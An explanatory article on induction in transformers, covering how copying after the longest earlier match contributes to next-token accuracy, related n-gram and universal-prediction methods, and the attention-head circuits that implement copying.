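# Induction in transformers: copying after the longest match, and its share of next-token accuracy

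## Next-token prediction, n-gram statistics and induction

In language models, induction means predicting that what followed an earlier occurrence of the recent text will follow it again. For example, a model can complete a repeated name by copying the rest from the first mention. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, learn to do this from ordinary training text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) identified the parts of small transformers that do the copying, and researchers have since tried to measure how much of a model's skill it accounts for. Their estimates range from about 1% to more than a third, and much of that spread comes from measuring different things under the same name.

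### Tokens, accuracy and loss

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word or, in practice, each possible next token. The context is the text available to the model when it makes the prediction, measured in tokens. It has a maximum length, which *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives as 32,768 tokens for Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model.

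Next-token accuracy is the share of positions at which the model's first choice, the token with the highest probability, is the token that actually comes next. Loss takes account of the probability itself. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, in units called nats, and lower is better. Here are both for four positions in one sentence, with invented probabilities:

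| Text so far | True next token | Its probability | First choice | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She boiled the | kettle | 0.30 | water | 1.20 |
| She boiled the kettle | and | 0.60 | and | 0.51 |
| She boiled the kettle and | made | 0.05 | poured | 3.00 |
| She boiled the kettle and made | tea | 0.70 | tea | 0.36 |

The first choice is right twice in four, so accuracy is 50%. The mean loss is 1.27 nats. Now suppose a better model raises the probability of "made" from 0.05 to 0.40 but still puts "poured" ahead of it at 0.50. Accuracy stays at 50%, while the mean loss drops to 0.75. A change inside a model can therefore look large on one measure and invisible on the other, which matters for anyone comparing a result in points of accuracy with a result in nats. (Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the number e raised to the power of the mean loss.)

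To use its context, a transformer has to move information from earlier positions to the current one, and attention is the step that does this. The model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position and revises it layer by layer. In each layer several attention heads work side by side. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, set out the calculation for a single head. From the vector at the current position i, the head computes a query q<sub>i</sub>. From each position j up to and including i, it computes a key k<sub>j</sub> and a value v<sub>j</sub>. The score of position j is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d:

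score(i, j) = q<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub> / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. The better a position's key matches the query, the more its value contributes to the output, and a poor match contributes almost nothing. Training determines what counts as a match separately for each head, so one head may respond to a token's identity and another to its distance from the current position.

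### Two sources of a prediction

Long before transformers, people predicted words by counting. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens, and n-gram statistics record, over a whole training corpus, which token follows each sequence of n−1 tokens. For pairs of words, or bigrams, the estimate is a simple ratio, where C is a count:

P(next word | current word) = C(current word, next word) / C(current word)

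Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a collection of questions that people asked a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. Using more of the preceding words makes the prediction more specific, but longer sequences soon become too rare to count reliably. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to give good estimates for whole sentences, because people keep writing new ones.

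A trained transformer's weights, the adjustable numbers that define the network, hold much of the same information as a table of n-gram counts, although the model contains no such table. This is clearest in a model with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current one. Elhage and colleagues showed that such a model can at best approximate the bigram probabilities of its corpus. Full-sized models also have this direct path from input to output, and it seems to help them predict pairs that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

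The other source is the current context. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy", as bigram statistics would suggest. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it assigns a much higher probability to "athan". The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the context.

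Corpus statistics still contribute something there, since "Nathan" is a common name, but they can't help with a made-up name. Suppose a story introduces a lighthouse keeper called Tobrel Quassimund, and a page later the text reads "Tobrel" again. We can treat each half of the name as one token for simplicity, though a real model would probably split it into several pieces and copy them one after another. The training corpus contains neither word, so both counts in the bigram ratio are zero and the table gives no prediction. Induction needs only the story, because it finds the earlier "Tobrel" in the context and predicts the token that followed it, "Quassimund".

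Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write this one-token pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. A and B can be any tokens, which distinguishes the rule from a stored table of frequent pairs. Olsson and colleagues use the name "induction heads" for the attention heads that find the earlier [A][B] and make B more likely. They note that the rule works as long as the patterns early in a context are representative of the patterns later in it.

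A single token is often followed by different tokens within the same text. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of "the", "San" and "New", each of which can have many successors. If an article mentions both San Francisco and San Diego, matching "San" alone is not enough to predict which name comes next. The usual remedy is longest-match copying, which prefers the earlier passage that matches the recent text over the most tokens.

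### Why text repeats itself

Copying is useful for predicting the next token because documents constantly repeat themselves. A novel uses its characters' names throughout, a technical article keeps returning to its terms, and a reply quotes the message it answers. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, give "the Dursleys" in the Harry Potter books and "public static void" in Java code as typical cases. Corpus statistics would predict "public static void" in any Java file because it is a fixed formula of the language, but a character's name may be new to the corpus, in which case it can only be copied from earlier in the book.

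Repetition makes a token easier to predict, especially when the token before it repeats too. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained a transformer of about 340 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and measured its loss on tokens that are rare in that corpus as they recurred within a context. The average loss was 5.79 nats at a rare token's first mention. At a second mention no more than 511 tokens later, it was 4.03 nats if the preceding token was different and 1.79 if it was the same. These losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.3%, 1.8% and 17%.

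A word is easier to predict when it has occurred recently, and the improvement is much larger when the token before it, the [A] of the pattern, also matches. However, this comparison is between different groups of tokens, and words that recur after the same neighbour, like the second halves of names, may have been easier to predict from the start. The result is still in the direction that induction would produce.

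*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) measures induction as accuracy on the second token of two-token names that have already appeared in the text. This tests copying cleanly, but it covers a small part of ordinary text and cannot by itself show what share of total accuracy comes from induction.

### Four meanings of "share"

When someone reports the share of next-token prediction that is due to induction, the number may be any of the following:

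- (a) The fraction of positions where copying could be right. The standard count is of repeated-bigram positions, those whose token, together with the token before it, already occurred as a pair in the context. It requires only the text and a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.
- (b) The accuracy of copying used alone. A program applies a copy rule at every position, with no corpus and no neural network, and the score is the percentage of tokens it gets right.
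- (c) The accuracy that copying adds to an n-gram baseline. This is the score of a predictor that combines corpus counts with copying, minus the score of the corpus counts alone.
- (d) What a model loses when copying is removed. Researchers either switch off induction heads in a finished model or train a new model without an incentive to copy, and then measure the fall in accuracy or the rise in loss.

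An invented example shows how much these figures can differ for one text. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 positions complete a pair that occurred earlier, so copying could be right at 30% of positions. But the rule must choose among earlier passages without seeing the answer, and it chooses wrongly at 80 of the 300, so copying alone scores 22%. An n-gram table gets 280 positions right, including 180 of the 220 that copying gets right, because many repeated phrases are common ones. Even a perfect combination of the two would get only 320 right, 4 percentage points more than the table alone. A transformer also predicts some of the 40 tokens that the table misses and copying gets right by using grammar or the topic, so removing copying might lower its accuracy by less than 4 points. The drop might also be larger, if other parts of the model depend on the copied information.

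In the web text that Lindqvist and Orvieto studied, 22.7% of tokens are at repeated-bigram positions, but only 1.7% remain if the pair must also be rare in the corpus. They took this restriction from *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), which calls the rare repeated pairs associative-recall hits and excludes common pairs such as "of the" because a model could simply have memorised them. *Just read twice* (2024) treats associative-recall hits as a test of recall from the context and all other tokens as a test of knowledge in the weights. This division is too sharp, because a common pair can also have occurred a few lines earlier, and that occurrence may decide the prediction. The 1.7% is better read as the share of the text where corpus statistics are of little help, and the 22.7% as an upper limit on what exact copying from the context could achieve.

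The choice of baseline matters just as much. *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) tested copying on the Pile, a large and varied public corpus. With the LLaMA-2 tokenizer, exact copying alone predicted the next token correctly at 32.6% of positions. Adding copying, including a version that accepts approximate matches, to n-gram statistics from 10.3 billion tokens of web text raised accuracy by 15.0 points. On the same test text, adding it to statistics from 383 billion tokens of the Pile's own training portion raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. This larger corpus came from the same sources as the test text and evidently already contained most of what copying could supply. On another test set, FineWeb, adding copying to the larger corpus's statistics lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, because the combined predictor sometimes used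 the context where the corpus was the better guide.

Studies can also differ in what they count as a correct prediction. Oskin built a copy rule from sixteen attention heads of Mistral-7B and added it to a simple word-based predictor on four novels. The rule applied at 10 to 20% of positions and raised the predictor's score by at most 1.6 points. This score measures how well the rule imitates the model, because predictions were compared with Mistral-7B's own first choice rather than the word the novelist wrote.

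Copying is hard to remove cleanly. Most heads perform several operations, so switching one off can remove more than copying. Oskin found that the median head in Mistral-7B gave its main operation only 23% of its attention, not counting attention to a few uninformative tokens. Changing the training also has side effects. Şahin and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on the Pile but excluded tokens at repeated-bigram positions, 31.7% of the data, from the training loss. After 5,000 training steps, its loss on new text was 3.76 nats, against 2.67 for an ordinary model. A control model with an equal number of random positions excluded reached 2.70, so the smaller amount of training signal does not explain the gap. But training only on positions where the text does not repeat a pair also favors avoiding repetition, which probably accounts for part of the 1.09-nat gap, in addition to the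 missing ability to copy.

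## Defining the longest-match copy rule

Copying is hard to isolate inside a model, but as a rule about text it takes only a few lines. Longest-match copying starts from a context of n tokens, x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, and predicts the next one as follows:

1. For each earlier position j, compare x<sub>j</sub> with x<sub>n</sub>, then x<sub>j−1</sub> with x<sub>n−1</sub>, and so on backwards until two tokens differ or the text begins. The number of agreeing tokens is the match length at j.
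2. Choose the position j with the greatest match length.
3. Predict x<sub>j+1</sub>, the token that came after it.

*A Universal Predictor Based on Pattern Matching* (Jacquet, Szpankowski and Apostol, 2002) traces the idea to Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, who used it to generate bits that look random. Their generator finds the longest match, taking the most recent if there are several, and outputs the opposite of the bit that followed it, whereas a predictor outputs the bit itself.

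Take this text as an example, with each word and full stop as one token:

> the red cat sat . the old cat ran . the red cat

The last token, "cat", has occurred twice before. Copying the token that followed its most recent occurrence gives "ran". But the word before that "cat" was "old", so the match is only one token long. The match at the first "cat" covers all three tokens of "the red cat", so the longest-match rule predicts "sat".

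Nothing repeats in the first five tokens. From the sixth token on, the rule gives:

| Latest token | Longest match | Match length | Prediction | Actual next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | 1 | red | old |
| old | none | 0 | none | cat |
| cat | cat | 1 | sat | ran |
| ran | none | 0 | none | . |
| . | . | 1 | the | the |
| the | . the | 2 | old | red |
| red | the red | 2 | cat | cat |
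| cat | the red cat | 3 | sat | (text ends) |

### Choices that affect the score

Two programs can both implement longest-match copying and still score differently on the same text. One reason is that several earlier passages can tie for the longest match. A program may then copy the token that followed the latest match, the one that followed the earliest, or the one that followed most often. Kim and colleagues count the tokens that follow all the longest matches, but this can also produce a tie. In their illustration, "international conference on" is followed once by "learning" and once by "deep".

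On fiction the choice may not matter much. Oskin compared four ways of choosing an earlier occurrence of the current word from the text alone, and their scores were within a tenth of a point of each other. Each gave only a little over half the gain from following Mistral-7B's own attention heads, so there was room for a better choice.

A program also needs a minimum match length, because a single matching "the" is weak evidence of what comes next. The right minimum depends on what the program can do instead of copying. Kim and colleagues use exact copying only when the match is longer than 8 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, or 9 with LLaMA-2's, and otherwise switch to approximate matching. *SAM Decoding* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses copying to draft text for a language model to check, with a match-length threshold of 5 tokens for switching to another drafting method. If there is no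 other method, even a one-token match may be worth using.

When nothing matches, the program can skip the position, predict the most frequent token so far, or use corpus statistics. (Infini-gram, a type of n-gram model, runs the same longest-match search over a whole training corpus.) In the example, the rule predicts five of the twelve tokens after the first and gets two right. Its accuracy is 17% if unmatched positions count as errors and 40% if they are excluded. A copying score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of positions where the rule made a prediction.

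Finally, matching can be exact or approximate. Pereira, Singer and Tishby (1996), in *Beyond Word N-Grams*, allow a wildcard that matches any word, so that the stored context "this *" fits a text ending in "but this was". Kim and colleagues instead treat two passages as similar if they lead to similar predictions. Their measure is

similarity = exp(−JSD(P<sub>1</sub>, P<sub>2</sub>))

where P<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> are the next-token probabilities after each passage, and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when they are identical. A small transformer estimates the similarity, and each earlier passage adds that amount to the count of its successor. (Attention heads can also give weight to partial matches, as *Learning Source Structure* (2026) notes.) With the LLaMA-2 tokenizer, approximate matching raised the accuracy of copying from 32.6% to 38.5% on the Pile and from 19.6%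 to 28.3% on FineWeb.

However, not all of that gain comes from copying. Kim and colleagues trained the small transformer to imitate a large language model, so its matching of similar passages relies partly on knowledge of the language. Exact matching is better for measuring the context's contribution separately from the corpus's.

### Finding the match quickly

Checking every earlier position takes time proportional to the length of the context, and the program has to repeat the check for each new token. A suffix array avoids this by listing all positions in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each one. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a binary search can find and count them. If the array covers a whole document, the program must ignore every occurrence that ends at or after the current position, or it may copy from text that is not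 yet in the model's context.

For a context that grows one token at a time, a suffix automaton is faster. Each of its states stands for the phrases that end at the same places in the text. A state has an edge for each token that has followed those phrases, and a link to a state for their shorter endings. In the update that Hu and colleagues describe, if the current state has an edge for the new token, the program follows it and the match grows by one. Otherwise, the program follows links to shorter endings until it finds a state with that edge. If there is none, the match length is zero.

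In the example, the match after the third "the" is ". the", which has only been followed by "old". When the next word is "red", the program drops the full stop, finds that "the" has been followed by "red" before, and extends the match to "the red". Each update takes constant time on average, because a match can't shrink by more than it has grown, though a single update can take time proportional to the length of the text.

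### Longer matches are rarer

A longer match is usually more reliable because more of what determines the next token is the same. In the example, "red" tells us which cat the sentence is about. But long matches are scarce, and Jacquet and colleagues give a formula for how scarce. In a sequence of n symbols, the longest match is typically about

(log n) / h

symbols long, where h is the entropy rate, the average loss of a perfect predictor. If h were 2.5 nats per token, a context of 1,000 tokens would give a match of about 2.8 tokens, and a context ten times as long would add only 0.9.

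The formula assumes a mixing source, meaning that distant parts of the sequence are almost independent. Documents violate this assumption, since a name from the first page can return on the last, and a quotation can produce a match of fifty tokens. Still, the formula seems to give about the right length for a typical match. Kim and colleagues searched contexts of up to 1,024 tokens and found that most matches were short. Many were shorter than three tokens, and for those, approximate matching was more accurate than exact copying.

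How well suffix matching works depends heavily on the type of text. *Fail Fast, Win Big* (2025) tested a program that drafts text this way and found almost no speed-up on the workloads it evaluated, which it attributes to a lack of matches in mathematical reasoning and in coding problems that a model answers in one go. The method is much faster when a coding agent works through files and error logs, where the same sequences recur. A share of accuracy measured on one kind of text may therefore be a poor guide to the share on another.

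### When one successor is not enough

Copying works best when a context has only one continuation, as with the second half of a name. It does worse when several continuations are legitimate, because it copies whichever one appeared earlier. Pereira and colleagues give an example in which "time" follows "and the first" with probability 0.6, "boy" with 0.2 and "world" with 0.1, which leaves 0.1 for words not yet seen there. If we copy from a random earlier occurrence, the copy is right with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.41, compared with 0.6 if we always predict "time".

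Jacquet and colleagues discuss the simplest case, a source that produces each bit independently, one value with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q. The copied bit is another random draw from the source, so it differs from the true next bit with probability 2pq. Always predicting the more common bit gives an error rate of q. With p = 0.9, the two error rates are 18% and 10%. This disproves earlier researchers' conjecture that longest-match copying is a universal predictor, meaning one that eventually does as well as a predictor that knows the source.

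The longest match typically has only a few earlier occurrences, often just one, so choosing the most frequent successor among them doesn't solve the problem. Jacquet and colleagues therefore keep only the last part of the match, a fixed fraction α of its length, then find every occurrence of this shorter ending and predict its most frequent successor. In a sequence of n symbols, the shorter ending occurs roughly n<sup>1−α</sup> times, which is about 250 for α = 0.6 and a million symbols. They proved that for mixing sources and α above one half, the error rate approaches the best possible one, with a gap that shrinks like a power of n.

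In a short context, shortening the match can discard the word that matters. If we shorten "the red cat" to "cat", the vote is tied, because "sat" and "ran" each follow "cat" once. If we keep "red cat", the only successor is "sat". The theorem guarantees that pooling is better in the long run, but a context of a few hundred tokens may contain too few matches to pool.

### Older predictors with contexts of varying length

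Several methods from data compression avoid having to choose a single match length. Prediction by partial matching counts successors for contexts of every length. Dębowski and Steifer (2020), in *Universal Coding and Prediction on Ergodic Martin-Löf Random Points*, analyse a version that estimates the probability of token a after the last k tokens as

P<sub>k</sub>(a) = (N(last k tokens, then a) + 1) / (N(last k tokens) + D)

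where N counts earlier occurrences and D is the number of different tokens. The method then averages over all k, giving more weight to short contexts at first and later to the lengths that have predicted the text well. If the seven different tokens in our example are the whole vocabulary, one-token contexts give "sat" and "ran" 2/9 each, while two- and three-token contexts give "sat" 2/8 and "ran" 1/8. The average comes to about 21% for "sat" and 19% for "ran". The method agrees with longest-match copying here, but only just.

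Dębowski and Steifer proved that always choosing the most probable token under this average achieves the lowest possible long-run error rate for every stationary ergodic source with a finite alphabet. Stationary means that the probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic means that they can be estimated from one long sample. This class is much broader than mixing sources. However, the guarantee applies to the average over a long sequence. They cite Bailey's proof that no method can estimate the probabilities ever more accurately at every step for all such sources.

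A context tree stores the same counts, and each step away from the root adds one older token to the context. Pereira and colleagues average over many such trees, and their mixture predicted text better than the single most probable tree. They also reserve some probability for successors not yet seen after a context. If the context has occurred c times with r different successors, the unseen ones share a probability of r/(c + r). After a single match this is one half, so "sat" would get a probability of only 50% after "the red cat".

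Ziv and Merhav (2018), in *On Context-Tree Prediction of Individual Sequences*, make no assumption about how the sequence was generated. Their predictor lengthens a context only after the longer version has occurred M times and the shorter one has been used M times. For every binary sequence, it eventually does as well as the best context tree chosen with hindsight, provided that the number of contexts in that tree grows more slowly than the sequence's length. No predictor can guarantee this if the number grows in proportion to the length. Longest-match copying accepts a context after one occurrence, so the number of contexts it uses can easily grow in proportion to the length of the text.

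Lempel–Ziv compression cuts a sequence into phrases, and its 1978 version ends each phrase as soon as it differs from all earlier ones. Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, turned this into a predictor whose context is the current, unfinished phrase. On every binary sequence, it eventually matches the best predictor with any fixed number of internal states. To do so, it must sometimes guess at random when 0 and 1 have followed the context about equally often. On the sequence 010101…, a predictor that always picks the more frequent symbol so far, and guesses only at exact ties, is wrong 75% of the time, while always predicting 0 is wrong 50% of the time.

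A drawback of this method is that the context resets to empty after each phrase. In our example, the last phrase, "red cat", is complete because it is new as a phrase, so the predictor ignores it when predicting the next token. The 1977 version of Lempel–Ziv instead makes each piece the longest one that has already occurred anywhere in the text. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) predicts the token that has most often followed the current piece. In our example, the previous piece is ". the", so the current piece is "red cat" and the prediction is "sat".

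Kosoy proved that this predictor makes at most m(1 + log<sub>2</sub> n) mistakes on a sequence of n symbols that divides into m pieces. This holds because each mistake within a piece eliminates at least half of the earlier occurrences that the piece could be a copy of. The bound is strong for highly repetitive sequences, but for 1,000 tokens it is below 1,000 mistakes only if the pieces average more than about 11 tokens. Ordinary prose has mostly short matches, so its pieces average far fewer tokens than that.

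None of these theorems gives an accuracy for real documents, so the methods have to be compared by experiment. *On Prediction Using Variable Order Markov Models* (Begleiter, El-Yaniv and Yona, 2011) tested six algorithms on English text, music and proteins. Prediction by partial matching and a variant of context-tree weighting, which averages over context trees, had the lowest average loss. A modified Lempel–Ziv method did best only on a different task, classifying proteins.

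## How attention heads carry out the copying

The predictors described so far search the text with suffix arrays, automata or trees of counts. A transformer must instead find matches by comparing vectors in its attention heads. Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in small attention-only transformers. In their two-layer models, a head in the first layer and a head in the second do the copying together. Olsson and colleagues then examined 34 transformers and found that heads with the same behaviour form in models of every size, as long as the model has more than one layer.

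### The two-head circuit

In the running example, "the red cat sat . the old cat ran . the red cat", the circuit predicts the token after the last "cat" in four steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of that token to the position's vector. The vector at "sat" now contains two pieces of information: the token is "sat", and "cat" came before it.
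2. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query from the current token, "cat", and computes its keys from the records. The query matches the keys at "sat" and "ran", because "cat" came before both.
3. Softmax turns the high scores at these two positions into large attention weights.
4. The head's values contain the identities of the tokens at the positions themselves, "sat" and "ran". The head adds these to the current position's vector in a form that raises the logits of the same two tokens. (A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and a final softmax over the vocabulary turns all the logits into probabilities.)

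Suppose the score is 5 at the two matching positions and 0 at the other eleven. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so each match gets e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times as much weight as any other position. "Sat" and "ran" then get 48% of the attention each, and the other eleven positions share the remaining 4%.

The head attends to the token after the earlier "cat", not to "cat" itself. Each key contains information from the previous position, so a search for the current token leads to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the central trick of the circuit.

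The previous-token head has a simpler task, but it has to ignore what the tokens are. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) says it can do this by using a constant direction present in the vectors at all positions, so that the score depends only on position. The paper also notes that no part of the circuit depends on what the tokens mean. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right successors, although the statistics of ordinary text were of no use there.

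Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by this behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must show prefix matching, meaning it attends to earlier tokens whose predecessors match the current or recent tokens, and copying, meaning its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Real heads have both properties only to a degree, so any count of induction heads depends on a cut-off.

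### Where to attend and what to copy

Prefix matching and copying correspond to two separate parts of an attention head. The QK (query-key) circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV (output-value) circuit determines how the attended token changes the logits. For a head in the first layer, Elhage and colleagues write each part as a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry in the QK table measures how strongly the head attends from one token to another, and each entry in the OV table measures how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

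"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to justify studying a head's OV circuit without asking why the head attended where it did. If we run the model once, record all its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held fixed, the logits in the second run are a sum of contributions from the individual tokens, apart from a normalization step.

In an idealized induction head, the large entries in both the OV and QK tables are on the diagonal. For the OV table, this means that attending to "sat" raises the logit of "sat", and likewise for every other token. The QK table compares the current token with the recorded predecessor of each earlier token, and the score is high when the two are the same.

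An induction head can favour copying a token without making that token the model's first choice. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined an induction head in a masked diffusion model, a type of language model that fills in hidden tokens in a text. In a random sample of 26 tokens, attending to a token tended to raise that token's own logit. Over the full vocabulary, however, the head gave the copied token the highest logit for only about one source token in five. Other heads and the bigram statistics in the weights also contribute to the logits.

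An earlier head can influence a later one through its query, key or value. In the standard circuit, it does so mainly through the key, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. The query doesn't depend on another head's output, because the current position's vector already contains the current token. *Induction in Both Directions* found a different arrangement in masked diffusion models. The position to fill in contains only a mask, so the query, like the key, needs information about the neighbouring token, and the same first-layer head helps to build both.

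If the induction head depends on the records, switching off the previous-token heads should stop the copying. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tried this on three open models, using a synthetic induction test:

| Model | Accuracy before | Without 8 or 9 previous-token heads | Without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
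| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The result is consistent with the circuit, but the models did poorly on the test even before any heads were removed. In OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same damage, so the evidence that the model depends on these particular heads is much weaker than in Pythia.

### Why one layer is not enough

A one-layer model has no earlier head to write the records. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that in the pattern [A][B] … [A], the vectors at [B] and the second [A] initially share no information. The key at "sat" can reflect only that token and its position, so nothing in it would match a query for "cat".

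One-layer models can still copy. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined were copying heads. But these heads select tokens to copy using statistics stored in the weights. They attend to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in the training corpus and raise those tokens' logits. For example, the name "Ralph" is often a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" elsewhere. After "R", a one-layer model can attend to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph", because the corpus contains that association.

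A one-layer head that relies on word pairs stored in its weights would not be able to copy the made-up name Tobrel Quassimund. Nothing in the weights makes "Quassimund" a likely successor of "Tobrel", so the head would not favor it when attending to earlier words. Familiar phrases also cause errors. If one head raises the probability of "in mind" and "at bay" after an earlier "keep", it must also raise the probability of "in bay" and "at mind", because the QK and OV tables can't represent the three words jointly.

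*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that the task gets harder for a one-layer transformer as the text gets longer. The task is to output the token that came after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. The proof uses a text that alternates between markers and bits and ends with a question mark. All the markers are 0 except one, which is also a question mark, so the correct final output is the bit after that marker.

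Suppose Alice knows the bits and Bob knows the markers. In a one-layer model, the score of a bit does not depend on the marker before it, so Alice can add up the contribution of all her bits to each head without knowing which marker is special. She sends Bob the totals, and he completes the calculation and reads off the bit he needs. With h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision, the length of her message is proportional to h × m × p. Because Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, a standard result implies that her message must be at least as long as her list of bits, which is about half the length of the text. The product h × m × p must therefore grow in proportion to the text's length n.

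A two-layer model can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n. But the theorem often does not rule out a one-layer solution in practice. If a layer has 16 heads, vectors of 1,000 numbers and 16-bit precision, the product of these three numbers is 256,000, which is more than the length of most contexts. Experiments give more direct evidence. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), one-layer models failed a synthetic copying task, while two-layer models solved it with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

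### Matching more than one token

The two-head circuit leaves "sat" and "ran" tied in the running example, because both followed "cat". To prefer "sat", the model also needs a record of "red". Some of Elhage and colleagues' two-layer models developed a first-layer head that attends somewhat further back than the previous token, presumably to allow longer matches.

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, found a clearer case. They randomly generated small artificial languages, each from a machine with up to 12 states that emits one symbol per step. They trained transformers to continue a list of strings from a language new to the model. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token. Applied one after the other, they gave each position a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer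 5 then attended to every token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the text's last two tokens. If the text ended in "nh", for example, it attended to each token that had followed an earlier "nh".

Akyürek and colleagues call such heads n-gram heads. An idealized n-gram head gives equal weight to every position whose n preceding tokens match the last n tokens of the text, and none to any other. With n = 1, this is the ordinary induction head. The layer-5 head matched tokens. It did not single out positions where the machine that generated the text had been in the same state, which it might have done if the model had learned the machine's structure.

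The model's predictions also resembled n-gram counts. Akyürek and colleagues compared them using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A 12-layer transformer differed on average by 0.21 from counts based on the last two tokens and by 0.36 from the true probabilities of the language. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network given only the token frequencies after the last two tokens, after the last one, and overall. For comparison, two transformers with different random starting weights differed by 0.11. The transformer therefore seems to combine counts for contexts of several lengths.

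To test whether longer matches help with ordinary text, the same researchers built fixed n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters. The models had equal numbers of parameters and trained on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public corpus. Heads for n = 1, 2 and 3 lowered a transformer's perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82, a reduction in loss of 0.07 nats. In GLA, another architecture, heads for n = 1 alone lowered perplexity by 0.11, and heads for all three lengths lowered it by 0.41. Longer matches clearly helped, and the ordinary transformer had not learned everything these heads could supply. But each fixed head came with a small trainable network, so the matching may not account for the whole gain.

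### A circuit that compares whole contexts

Idealized n-gram heads respond only to exact matches. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer circuit that also gives weight to partial matches. The circuit has k heads in the first layer and one in the second. Each first-layer head attends a different distance back, from one position to k, so each position then has a record of its own token and the k tokens before it.

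The second-layer head compares the last k tokens of the text with the k tokens before each candidate, meaning each position whose token it could copy. Let T be the last position and s the candidate. The score is

score(s) = β<sub>1</sub>[x<sub>T</sub> = x<sub>s−1</sub>] + β<sub>2</sub>[x<sub>T−1</sub> = x<sub>s−2</sub>] + … + β<sub>k</sub>[x<sub>T−k+1</sub> = x<sub>s−k</sub>]

where each square bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The numbers β<sub>1</sub> to β<sub>k</sub> are weights in the model that set how much agreement at each place counts, starting with the most recent token.

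Softmax then raises e to the power of the score. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, agreement at place r multiplies the candidate's weight by e<sup>β<sub>r</sub></sup>. If all the β are equal, a candidate that agrees at j places has a weight of e<sup>jβ</sup>. The weight grows exponentially with the overlap because the head adds up matches before the softmax.

Finally, the head copies each candidate's token in proportion to its weight. The probability of a next token m is the total weight of the candidates where m occurs, divided by the total weight of all candidates. D'Angelo and colleagues group the candidates by the places where they agree and obtain

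P(m) = (e<sup>κ</sup>/D + Σ<sub>M</sub> exp(β<sub>M</sub>) N<sub>M</sub>(m)) / (e<sup>κ</sup> + Σ<sub>M</sub> exp(β<sub>M</sub>) N<sub>M</sub>)

The symbols are:

- M is a set of places, chosen from 1 to k. The sum covers every possible set, including the empty one.
- β<sub>M</sub> is the sum of β<sub>r</sub> over the places r in M.
- N<sub>M</sub> is the number of candidates whose context agrees with the current one at the places in M and nowhere else.
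- N<sub>M</sub>(m) is the number of those candidates whose token is m.
- D is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- κ is the score of a special token at the beginning of the text. Without such a token, both terms with e<sup>κ</sup> disappear.

In this construction, the head outputs a set of probabilities directly, whereas in an ordinary model the same weighted vote would be one of many contributions to the logits. D'Angelo and colleagues proved the result for a simplified transformer that has no feed-forward layers and stores the outputs of different heads side by side instead of adding them.

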